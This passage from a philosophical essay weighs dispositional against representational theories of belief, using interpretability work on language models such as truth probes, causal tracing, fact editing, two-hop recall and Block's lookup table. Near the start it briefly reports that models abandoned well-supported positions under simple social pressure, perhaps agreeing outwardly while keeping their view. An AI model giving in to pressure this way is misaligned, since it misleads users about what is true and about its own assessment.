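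Schwitzgebel qualified his exception for common knowledge by citing work by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), they looked for commitments so basic to a view of the world that almost nothing could dislodge them. They found that models abandoned well-supported positions under fairly simple social pressure.

This counts against the stability that Schwitzgebel requires, except where the pressure included real evidence. The models may still have had beliefs before they gave in, since people also give up beliefs under pressure. They may also have kept those beliefs while agreeing outwardly, as people sometimes do to avoid conflict. A truth probe could help show whether the internal state changed when the model gave in.

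Smolin and Wilder suggest that behavioural studies can specify what researchers should look for inside a model, and their z is an obvious target. A researcher could train a probe to predict z from a model's activations, then shift the activations and see whether all 16 answers changed as the equation predicts. A state that passed this test would follow the model's own view, even where that view was wrong, and would guide decisions as well as verdicts about sentences. That would be much better evidence for the second premise than a probe trained on correct answers. For now, the behavioural and internal evidence come largely from different models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest results include those for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose activations outside researchers cannot record, while the largest models in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study had only about 14 billion parameters.

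## Whether the internal states have the form strong representationalism requires

Even a state that followed a model's own view of a question and guided its decisions would support only the second premise of the argument against dispositionalism. The third premise requires the state to have the right form, and a state could guide behaviour well without having anything like it. On strong representationalism, the version of representationalism that Schwitzgebel attacks in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, the belief that there is beer in the fridge is a stored item with exactly that content (Presence), and the item is either there or not (Discreteness). The item combines with other beliefs and with desires to cause inferences and actions, because of its content or inner features that correspond to that content (Kinematics). The believer retrieves that item and not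 others with similar contents (Specificity).

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that strong representationalists have trouble explaining which representations cause an action, which ones a person has stored, and how a belief can be gained or lost gradually. He is writing about people, but researchers can investigate the same difficulties more directly in a language model.

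### A billion beliefs about beer

In *New Paper in Draft* (2023), a blog post with an excerpt from the same work, Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia getting up from the couch to fetch a beer and asks which of her beliefs explains why she went to the kitchen. It might be the belief that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge, or that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. If such contents can vary in nine respects, such as location, brand and number, and each respect has ten possible values, there are a billion of them. Cynthia would agree to any of them without seeming to work anything out, so it is natural to say that she believes them all.

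Presence then implies that Cynthia has a billion representations of the beer. Specificity implies that she retrieved some exact number of them before she stood up, whether 1, 37 or 814,406. Schwitzgebel thinks this is absurd. If someone explains that she went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, nobody should expect a brain scanner to prove that the real cause was her belief about Lucky Lager in the door. He compares her action to the First World War, which had no single cause that one precisely correct sentence could state.

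The comparison doesn't settle how minds work, since a surprising architecture can still be real. Specificity also has consequences that are testable in principle. If Cynthia acted only on the representation that there is beer in the fridge, she should still get up after someone erased her representation of the brand. Researchers can't do this to a person, but they can attempt something similar with a model.

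A representationalist can avoid the billion items by giving Cynthia one complex representation, perhaps a labelled map of the kitchen that allows for uncertainty. The sentences about beer would all be rough descriptions of the map. Schwitzgebel objects that this threatens Presence, because the map would only imply that there are at least three beers, and people don't believe everything their representations imply. Someone who knows no geometry can have a map with a triangle on it without believing that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. He also doubts that such a complex representation would fit into working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at a given moment. If only part of the map enters working memory, the representationalist has to say which part, and the original problem returns.

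The map would also have to keep growing. Cynthia believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, and that the table came from Ikea. If she has a separate representation for each belief, each will have many near-duplicates. If one representation of the whole world contains them all, it is active whenever she reasons about anything, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieves one belief and combines it with another.

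Schwitzgebel thinks this last possibility would ruin the theory, but it is close to how some language models work. A dense model uses all its weights for every word, so it does not retrieve only the weights for one fact. Its activations do vary from one sentence to the next, so a representationalist would have to look for retrieval there.

### Core and tacit beliefs

Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge, so presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on. Storing each of these beliefs separately would require infinitely many representations. Representationalists noticed this difficulty in the late 1970s and responded by distinguishing core beliefs, whose contents a person has explicitly stored, from tacit beliefs, whose contents she can quickly derive from the core ones. If Cynthia has stored that there are four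 bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, she can derive that there are fewer than five and, since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer, that there are four bottles of beer.

Schwitzgebel replies that this makes the supposedly normal case rare. If Cynthia had stored even 1% of her billion beer beliefs, she would have 10 million representations of one minor set of facts, so nearly all her beliefs must be tacit. If the representationalist concedes this and says that believing P requires only a stored representation from which P quickly follows, the theory attributes too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Before doing the sum, most people did not believe this about 112 and were only disposed to come to believe it.

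Schwitzgebel adds that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could find one. In *Against dispositionalism* (2018), they consider whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. If she has stored only that there are eight, she should be slower to judge that there are fewer than 127, because she has to infer it and inference takes time.

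They don't claim that response times alone can identify stored beliefs, since the prediction holds only if all else is equal. A person may take longer to recall an old password she has stored than to confirm that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush, though she has surely never considered that comparison.

In practice it seldom is. Schwitzgebel points out that response times also depend on how long people take to process the language. "Fewer than 127" is longer and odder than "eight", so it might slow people down whatever they had stored. An experimenter could reduce this problem by varying what people learn and keeping the question the same. One group might learn that a box contains eight coins and another that it contains fewer than 127, and both could then judge "The box contains fewer than 127 coins". If the second group answered faster, the first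 group may have had to infer the answer, although the second group's familiarity with the wording might also explain the difference. Schwitzgebel is right that the test is difficult, but he goes too far in calling the distinction useless.

### Storage, access and fragmentation

Discreteness is hardest to accept when a belief fades or shows only some of the time. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that "believe" is a vague word, and that a careful speaker will sometimes neither affirm nor deny that someone believes something. One of his examples is a person who gradually loses the ability to recall and recognise a name over a lifetime. Another is someone who reads an email saying that a bridge will be out, sets off towards it anyway, and remembers the email only as she approaches. It is unclear whether she believed, when she left home, that the bridge was out.

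Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer by distinguishing storage from access. On their view, a mind either has or lacks a given representation, but access to it comes in degrees. It can be available to more or fewer mental systems, under more or fewer conditions, and with more or less effort. The driver had stored the information about the bridge but failed to access it when she chose her route. Someone who can recognise a name but not recall it still has the name stored. They argue that such cases seem to lack a yes-or-no answer because the stories omit details that an experiment could supply.

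Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also favour fragmentation, the view that the mind stores beliefs in separate groups, which may contradict one another and come into use on different occasions. Philosophers often describe representationalism with the metaphor of a "belief box", but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the metaphor to distinguish believing something from, say, wanting it, not to imply that all beliefs are stored together. Separate storage would explain how the philosopher David Lewis could once believe that Nassau Street and the nearby railroad were parallel, while also believing that one ran north–south and the other east–west. It might also explain how someone can sincerely endorse racial equality but cross the street to avoid a person of another race.

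Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that in the contexts where philosophers usually talk of fragments, the term doesn't refer to anything psychological. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly accuse dispositionalists who adopt fragmentation of restating the data. They think representationalists can do better by pointing to real divisions in the mind's architecture. But if a representationalist assigns two beliefs to different fragments only because a person acts on them at different times, the representationalist is restating the data too.

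Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also argue that Schwitzgebel's revisions to dispositionalism fail, and they call its advantage in handling in-between cases merely alleged. The distinction between storage and access weakens that advantage, but it also makes Discreteness hard to confirm in people, because losing a stored item and losing access to it may affect a person's behavior in the same way. Researchers can at least look for the item in a language model.

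### What a truth probe detects

A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a belief dispositional, meaning only that it is inactive but ready for use. He contrasts it with a judgement, which someone actively makes at a particular time. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the inactive beliefs and the activations would encode the judgements.

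Truth probes measure a model's activations only after a researcher has given it a sentence, but presence concerns what a believer has stored before anyone raises the subject. When a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, we can't tell from the score whether the model retrieved a stored item with that content or evaluated the sentence in some other way.

Probes also classify some statements that a model is unlikely to have stored one by one. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, which a model can work out, and these probes also worked on Spanish vocabulary, which a model has to learn. So the same direction seems to mark both what a model has learned and what it derives. A probe would probably score "There are fewer than 127 planets" as highly as "There are eight planets". It might also give a high score to "112 is not divisible by 3" if the model did the calculation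 while processing the sentence. A researcher could not tell whether the model had already believed this or had just worked it out.

The layer at which a probe begins to work might be a rough counterpart to response time, since stored facts could become detectable at earlier layers than inferred ones. Poulis and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their probes worked on plain statements about cities several layers before they worked on negated ones. But this may only mean that the word "not" takes extra processing, whatever the model has stored, so Schwitzgebel's objection to response times applies to layers too.

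A truth score also doesn't identify what the model takes to be true. "Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" might receive the same score. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's interpretation of the belief box, the box stands for the attitude of belief and the sentence inside it for the content. A representationalist could use this distinction to argue that a truth direction is more like the box. Researchers would still have to find the content and show that the model represents it as true. This is especially important for a long passage, in which a model may accept some claims and reject others.

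Discreteness could be true even though the score is graded. Noise in the measurement could produce many different scores from a state that is only ever on or off. Even if the state itself varies by degrees, it might measure the model's confidence in a content that is fully present. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number between 0 and 1 could predict a model's decisions is compatible with this.

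A better test of Discreteness would follow one fact while a model learned it. If the model began at about the same time to state the fact, draw conclusions from it and reject denials of it, a single item might have appeared. If it acquired these abilities one by one over a long stretch of training, it would spend much of that time between believing and not believing the fact.

### Where a model stores a fact

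To find stored items, researchers have to connect particular facts with particular parts of the network. Chalmers describes an influential attempt from 2022, in which Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing. They gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations at different layers to see which brought "Paris" back. The last layer before the output mattered most, as one would expect, followed by certain activations in a middle layer.

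Researchers could make the model complete the sentence with "Rome" by changing the network at a middle layer. The changed model would also advise people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. The advice is better evidence of a stored belief than the completion, because Kinematics implies that changing a belief should change the conclusions that depend on it.

But the new "belief" was fragile. Chalmers reports that the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". The editing method also seemed more sensitive to words than to concepts, so the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who had stored the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should be able to use it to answer questions about either the tower or the city.

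A representationalist could say that the model had stored the new proposition but could not access it from the city's name. This reply is weaker if the model could still name the tower when asked about Paris, because some unedited part of the network would then support the old answer. The model would have separate associations from the tower to the city and from the city to the tower, whereas strong representationalism leads us to expect a single proposition that the model uses to answer questions in both directions.

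A successful edit is also poor evidence of where a fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not predict which layers would be best to edit. They could change a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. One possible explanation is that an edit leaves the old information in place and adds a stronger signal that overrides it. If so, researchers who change a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" have not necessarily found the item that produced "Paris".

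### Two-step recall

The nearest counterpart in language models to the reaction-time test uses questions that can be answered by combining two facts. A model may complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because it has stored that fact, or it may combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The extra step might show in a person only as a short delay, but researchers can look for the step itself in a model.

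Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found internal features that stood for Texas and helped produce the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, much as Kinematics requires.

They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the model apparently produced the answer partly by recall and partly by inference. This is hard to fit into the distinction between core and tacit beliefs. A representationalist could say that the model had stored the conclusion as well as the premises, but would have to explain why a single answer drew on both. Specificity would also require an exact account of which representations were responsible.

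Models can also fail to combine facts they have learned. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts that appeared in separate documents. The models could combine two such facts if they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They sometimes succeeded when one fact was a real one the model already knew. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o are now well behind the best systems, so newer models may do better.

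Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could describe this as a failure of access, as in the case of the driver and the bridge. The models had stored the invented facts and could produce them when asked, but could not combine them without writing something down. Yet representationalists say that a representation is a belief when it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning, and these facts were ready for only some reasoning. So even if the models stored the facts completely, they only partly believed them, and the distinction between storage and access doesn't remove the in-between case.

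### Concepts, propositions and thought logging

Chalmers distinguishes detecting the concepts a system is using, as when researchers find a feature for Texas, from identifying its attitudes to propositions, such as a belief about Texas. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers know which proposition the system represents, they still have to determine whether it believes the proposition, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

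Some of the best-known work on the internal states of language models concerns concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that converts a model's activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning. In 2024, researchers trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, only about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Claude evidently had something like a concept of the bridge, but the unit did not indicate whether Claude believed that the bridge was red, long, or in California.

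Chalmers discusses a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues that comes closer to finding propositions. They trained one probe to detect people's names in a text and another to detect countries. A third probe matched each name to its country, using a part of the activation where the model gives matching values to things that belong together. The researchers could then recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

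The model can combine the parts of these contents in different ways, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect of beliefs. This is better evidence for structured representations than any truth score could provide. But the model had just processed a text containing the facts, so the probes detected its record of that text rather than beliefs it had stored in training.

Chalmers proposes a larger goal, "thought logging", which would produce a running list of a system's attitudes. The log for a system playing chess might include the goal of winning, followed by a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. He doubts that a complete log is possible, because of the problem of tacit belief. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. He suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes, or letting researchers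 search for attitudes that meet some criterion. A truth probe allows only a limited search, because the researcher has to think of a sentence before she can find out how the model assesses it.

Chalmers would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms were responsible for them. Such a log could in principle show that strong representationalism is true. For Cynthia, it would have to include an item with exactly the content that there is beer in the fridge, and the item would have to be there before she thought of having a beer. The item would be definitely present or absent. It would lead to her getting up, while items with closely related contents would not, and removing it would change only the actions and inferences that depended on it. None of the methods Chalmers reviews comes close to producing such a log for a language model.

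An accurate log would not by itself support Presence or Specificity. Chalmers holds that a system can have attitudes to propositions without a language of thought, and without an architecture in which beliefs and desires are basic parts. The log might contain the entry "believes that there is beer in the fridge" because of a complicated pattern across the whole network. Such a log would still be useful for predicting and explaining what the system did.

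### Maps and distributed representations

Representationalists need not accept all four commitments. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum prefer representations that resemble sentences, but say that representationalism does not require them. Chalmers is willing to include map-like representations, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, in a broad class of attitudes. Such a map can be accurate or inaccurate even though it isn't built like a sentence.

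The board representation that Li and colleagues found in their Othello model seems to be map-like. Many facts follow from it, such as that there are more black pieces than white, without the model having to store each one separately. Similarly, a single representation of the eight planets could support the beliefs that there are fewer than nine planets and that there are fewer than 127. The strong representationalist has to ask which of these beliefs is core, but neither has to be if the representation is a map.

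If beliefs are map-like, the question of which consequences someone believes comes up again. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations*, found no clear line between the consequences people believe and the rest. He also wondered whether there was a fact of the matter about which kind of representation people have, or only competing models with different strengths and weaknesses. For a language model, researchers could count only the consequences that the model readily states and relies on in its other answers. This would be a sensible rule, but researchers would then be deciding what the model believes from its dispositions.

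A representation can also be distributed, meaning that many weights jointly store a fact and also help to store others. The network may then have no separate part for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Distributed storage would make it less surprising that researchers can edit a fact far from where tracing locates it, that an edit changes only some of the relevant answers, and that a model can reach "Austin" by two routes at once. Discreteness and Specificity would then hold approximately at best, because there might be no exact answer to how many items the model had stored or which of them it had used.

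In his 2016 post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel left open whether connectionist networks, which include language models, are best described in terms of language-like representations, map-like ones or something else. He thought it premature to commit to a representationalist picture until cognitive science had settled this. The evidence from language models favours a mixture. They bind names to countries somewhat as a sentence does, can represent a game board somewhat as a map does, and seem to spread information about the Eiffel Tower over much of the network.

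The third premise is therefore plausible only if it is weakened to require internal states that carry information about the world and help to guide the model's output. Schwitzgebel can accept this weaker premise. In *New Paper in Draft*, he grants that some low-level mechanism explains Cynthia's behaviour and that it may be at least partly representational. He denies only that its parts must correspond in any simple way to the beliefs we attribute to her. To use such internal states against him, a critic would have to show that a model's beliefs consist in them, even if the correspondence is not simple.

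## Whether internal structure constitutes belief or explains the dispositions

Suppose researchers found a state in a language model that satisfied the first three premises of the argument against dispositionalism, at least in a form a moderate representationalist would accept. The fourth premise is that this state, rather than the model's dispositions, would then constitute the model's beliefs. No probe can establish this, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give two philosophical arguments for it, one about what causes behaviour and one about what explains behaviour.

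### The causation dilemma

Joe goes to the fridge because he believes there is beer in it, so a theory of belief should allow beliefs to cause behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalism can't allow this. A glass's fragility doesn't break the glass until something hits it, and they say a disposition to act likewise causes no behaviour without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation.

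But a stored representation also does nothing until something activates it. Cynthia's representation of the beer does nothing until she wants a drink, and a language model's weights do nothing until someone sends the model text. On both the representational and the dispositional theory, then, a belief affects behavior only when something triggers it.

The dilemma concerns what causes a disposition to manifest once its trigger has occurred. The dispositionalist can answer that the cause is the categorical base, the structure that underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this base must be either neural or psychological. They reject a neural base because no brain area or kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief, so the base would be an enormous list of alternatives with too little in common to support predictions. If the base is psychological, the only available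 candidates are mental representations. Representations would then have the causal role of beliefs, and it is unclear what would make the theory dispositionalist.

Their objection to neural bases would also rule out fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* lists glass vases, china cups and ancient manuscripts as fragile things. Manuscripts crumble and vases shatter for different reasons, so the base of fragility in general is also a list of alternatives. We can still predict that fragile things will break, because each has some structure that makes it break easily. Different believers could likewise have different bases for the same belief.

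The psychological side of the dilemma is harder to avoid here, because the first three premises already grant that representations underlie the model's dispositions. But the theory becomes representationalist only if whatever causes the effects we attribute to a belief is itself the belief. A vase shatters because of how its molecules are bonded, but fragility can't simply be that kind of bonding, since a manuscript can be fragile without it.

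An explanation that uses "because" does not always cite an inner cause. Schwitzgebel notes that some explanations are not causal at all, as when we say that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential. Saying that a vase broke because it was fragile also tells us that a china cup would probably have broken too, which a description of the vase's bonding does not. Similarly, if Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, we can expect someone with a different brain but the same dispositions to do the same.

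Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Schwitzgebel can't deny that beliefs have effects. Believing P, and believing that if P then Q, can cause a person to believe Q, and Schwitzgebel himself counts a readiness to draw such inferences among a believer's dispositions.

Schwitzgebel treats the mental states that figure in cognitive dispositions as placeholders, which we could in principle eliminate all at once by a method called Ramsification. Instead of naming each state, we describe the whole pattern to which it belongs. A tiny version for beer would say that there are states X and Y such that:

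- someone in X who wants a beer usually goes to the fridge;
- someone in X usually enters Y when a guest asks what there is to drink in the house;
- someone in Y usually offers the guest a beer.

X is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and Y is the belief that there is beer in the house. A full version of the description would also replace "wants" with a placeholder. The description allows X to cause Y, but it does not specify what either state is made of or whether either has the structure of a sentence.

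This answers the objection about inference well, but it makes the theory a little less superficial than it first appears, because a creature fits the description only if it has states that lead to one another in the right way. The description still does not commit Schwitzgebel to stored representations, since almost anything could count as X, including a pattern spread across a whole network.

### From the best explanation to what belief is

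Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum let the dispositionalist accept representations in low-level processing, but they deny that representations could explain the central facts about belief without being part of its nature. They hold that, for anything natural science studies, we should accept the metaphysics of whatever figures in successful explanations. On this principle, if representations explain how people draw inferences and change their minds, then beliefs are representational. They also cite the principle as the reason the dispute is not merely about words.

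The principle fits some famous cases. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O because H₂O explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. But the thing that explains something is not always identical to it. A doctor might explain a patient's hot temper by an overactive thyroid gland. That would give us reason to believe the gland is overactive, but a hot temper isn't an overactive gland, because plenty of people with healthy glands are hot-tempered.

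A successful explanation of a language model's answers gives us reason to think the representations it mentions exist. We still have to decide whether "belief" is more like "water" or "hot temper". Many philosophers would say that a liquid with a different chemistry isn't water, however closely it resembles water. Hardly anyone would deny that a man who flies into a rage at every small provocation is hot-tempered, even if his glands are normal.

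The answer also depends on which facts we want to explain. Human representations may best explain how people sort cards. But if Joe, Rudolfo the alien tax lawyer and a chatbot all say that a field goal is worth three points and use this to work out a game's score, a single explanation of what all three do has to be based on something they share. That might be a pattern of dispositions or a more abstract kind of representation.

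### Role and realizer functionalism

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "belief" names. Functionalists agree that a state's role makes it a belief. Role functionalists say that believing P is the property of having some state or other that plays the role, while realizer functionalists say that the belief is the particular state that plays it in a given creature. Similarly, a role functionalist would say that a vase's fragility is the property of having some structure that makes the vase break easily, and a realizer functionalist would say that it is the structure itself. On the realizer view, fragility in manuscripts is different from fragility in vases, because different structures make them fragile.

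Suppose a state S in a Llama model plays the role of believing that Paris is in France. A realizer functionalist says S is the model's belief, and that the belief causes the model's answer because S does. A role functionalist says the model believes Paris is in France because it has some state that plays this role, which happens to be S. Both think S qualifies because of its role, so neither would call a copy of S a belief if a researcher put it in another network where no later layer used it.

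So even if realizer functionalism is correct, the fourth premise is less damaging to dispositionalism than it sounds. The model's beliefs would be internal states, but we might still have to examine its dispositions to identify them.

Schwitzgebel calls the debate between the two kinds of functionalism a metaphysical rabbit hole, and he has not always insisted on one side. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that he was once willing to identify believing with a categorical state if that state was accompanied by the right dispositions in every world with our laws of nature. They object that no neural state would meet this condition. He could agree and give that as his reason for keeping the dispositional account.

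A separate question is where the description of the role comes from. The two questions together allow four positions:

| | Everyday expectations about believers set the role | Laws that cognitive science discovers set the role |
|---|---|---|
| Believing is having some state that plays the role | Dispositionalism with placeholders for cognitive states | Psychofunctionalism, with belief as a role property |
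| A belief is the state that plays the role | Dispositionalism that identifies belief with its categorical base | Psychofunctionalism, with beliefs as inner items |

For language models, the choice of column matters more than the choice of row, because it can change who has beliefs. The choice of row changes only what "belief" refers to. If Rudolfo never rationalised, for example, he would be a believer by everyday expectations but perhaps only a borderline one by the laws of dissonance.

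### Aliens and schmelief

In his 2016 post on the dispute, Schwitzgebel considered how to answer someone who thinks cognitive science has already settled it in favour of representations. The most conciliatory answer, which he called the implementational response, is that a person may have the dispositions of a believer by manipulating representations in just the way representationalists suppose. The two theories would then disagree only about marginal or imaginary cases, in which something has the architecture or the dispositions but not both. He thought this answer conceded too much, partly because he expected the real architecture to be messier than representationalists suppose.

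Schwitzgebel preferred what he called the what-we-care-about response. On this view, we want an account of belief because we want to predict and explain behaviour and experience. Suppose we met an alien species that acted and felt almost exactly as we do but had a very different internal architecture. An account that put architecture first would apparently have to deny that the aliens believed what they seemed to believe. He thought we should prefer an account that puts behaviour and experience first.

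The 2022 post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* describes one of these aliens, Alpha-1. Nobody knows how Alpha-1's mind works, but it has all the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge, and Schwitzgebel says this should be enough for us to regard it as having that belief. In *Superficialism About Belief* he adds a reverse case, similar to that of Andi and the giraffes, in which a creature has an architecture as close to ours as possible but none of the dispositions that go with thinking plaid dungarees hideous. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say that this creature finds them hideous.

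These cases count strongly against tying belief to the details of human architecture, but less against representationalism in general, because Alpha-1 might have internal states that represent beer and fridges in an unfamiliar format. To refute a moderate representationalist, Schwitzgebel needs an alien that has all the right dispositions but no such states, and it is less clear whether that alien would have beliefs.

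Schwitzgebel introduces "schmelief" to show that a narrower word for belief would be less useful. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different deep architecture, so we say that he "schmelieves" it. When you choose birthday presents, you will want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". You would also need this word for new acquaintances, because you wouldn't know their architecture. He concludes that "lululieve" is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

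This argument gives better support to a claim about what we should mean by "belief" than to one about what we already mean. Jewellers can use the word "jade" for two different minerals, but a geologist needs to distinguish them. A cognitive scientist might similarly need to distinguish belief from schmelief if people formed and forgot them in different ways. Schwitzgebel himself suspects that everyday thinking about belief contains conflicting strands, including a tendency to treat beliefs as stored inner causes.

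Under the 2022 post, a commenter, Devin, proposed that we recognise both superficial "attitudes of belief" and "cognitive states of belief". In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel replied that he was glad Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum were studying the cognitive states but wished they would not call them belief. He described this as a choice of terminology to make on practical grounds. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would disagree, because they think science discovers what belief is.

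The practical case for a superficial notion of belief is weaker for language models than for friends. We have a lifetime's experience of how people with Trina's dispositions behave, but much less experience of any particular model. Knowing how a model produces its answers might therefore help us predict what it will do in untested situations. Schwitzgebel allows for this kind of interest in architecture, because it supports the behaviour we care about.

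### Block's lookup table

The best counterexample to superficial theories is a machine that behaves the right way but has the wrong internal structure. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that could hold an hour's typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side made sense, perhaps by asking themselves how a particular person would reply. When a user typed a sentence, the machine would find all the listed conversations that began with it, pick one at random, and print the next sentence. Each time the user replied, it would search again using the whole conversation so far.

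Nobody could build this machine, because even a 100-word conversation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would give 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings to check. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He concludes that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any wit in its replies would belong to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we stop thinking he is brilliant once we learn his method.

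Block was writing about intelligence, but the example also works for belief. If someone asks for the capital of France, the machine outputs "Paris". If they mention that a friend is flying to the French capital, it can recommend restaurants in Paris. While the conversation lasts, the machine seems to meet the conditions for belief*. It even has something like cognitive dispositions, since each new sentence narrows the list of conversations and so makes some later replies more likely. Yet it is odd to say that the machine believes anything about Paris.

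A dispositionalist could reply that the machine presumably has no experiences, so on Schwitzgebel's full theory it is at most an in-between case. This does not help with belief*, which doesn't require experience. The dispositionalist could instead accept that the machine believes* that Paris is the capital. That is less strange than it sounds, because the term is only meant to help us describe and predict a system, and someone typing to the machine could predict its replies quite well by treating it as a believer. Anyone who rejects this has to admit that belief depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

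Even this admission would not establish the fourth premise. Block says his conclusion rules out only some kinds of internal processing and doesn't require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Human and Martian psychologists discover that the two species think by different mechanisms. One species might reason directly with sentences of its spoken language, while the other first translates them into a more logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent.

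Block also anticipates the complaint that his machine might have "shmintelligence", which could be just as good as intelligence. He replies that the machine fails because its processing lacks the richness that intelligence requires, not because it differs from us. He admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. So one could accept both his verdict on the machine and Schwitzgebel's verdict on Alpha-1 by holding that a believer needs the right dispositions and must not produce them from a giant table.

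Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a similar approach to language models. They think everyday practice gives us a reason to attribute beliefs to a model that seems to have them, unless we find a special reason not to. They add that these beliefs need not be realized in the same way as ours, just as an animal's beliefs need not. Evidence that a model was giving canned responses would be a reason to withdraw the attribution.

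Language models are not, in general, lookup tables. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, far more than the number of weights in any model. So a model has to reuse the same mechanisms for different prompts. Truth probes transfer between arithmetic and geography, which is some evidence of this reuse, though a model could still have memorised particular answers. Probing can therefore support attributing beliefs to a model by answering Block's worry, and a dispositionalist who excludes lookup tables has reason to use this evidence.

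Block's machine also bears on a dilemma that Schwitzgebel poses for representationalists in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*. He argues that if they count a system as storing a representation whenever it has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists using misleading language, and if they instead require a specific architecture, they run a greater risk of being wrong about how minds work. A middle position is to require some reusable state that carries the information and contributes to many different answers. The machine has no such state for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because each conversation has its own entry in the table. A person or a language model might well have one.

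This is probably the most defensible way to give internal structure a role in belief. It requires a reusable state as well as the dispositions, so it conflicts with a strictly superficial theory. But the fourth premise is that the state is the belief and the dispositions are only its effects, which is much harder to defend.

### The concession of 2016

In 2016, Schwitzgebel offered to abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science ever found the architectural structure for a given belief, but such a structure would have to meet demanding conditions. The structure for believing that one's daughter is at school, for example, would have to be present in everyone with the relevant dispositions and absent from everyone without them, including someone who thought her daughter was at the dentist. Scientists would also have to be able to recognise it without first checking the person's dispositions.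 Otherwise "the structure for this belief" would just mean "whatever gives a person these dispositions", which a dispositionalist already accepts.

A truth direction can't constitute a particular belief, because it isn't specific to any one belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes how researchers use a single probe to judge any number of new statements. The probe's direction therefore can't be what distinguishes one of a model's beliefs from another.

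A single direction also seems unlikely to mark everything a model accepts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes for correct answers in several models. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On HaluEval, which contains correct and made-up answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than chance. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one, with a cosine of 0.08. Training on several sets together improved transfer, by 31 percentage points on science questions in Qwen2-7B, but a jointly trained probe may combine directions that are separate in the model.

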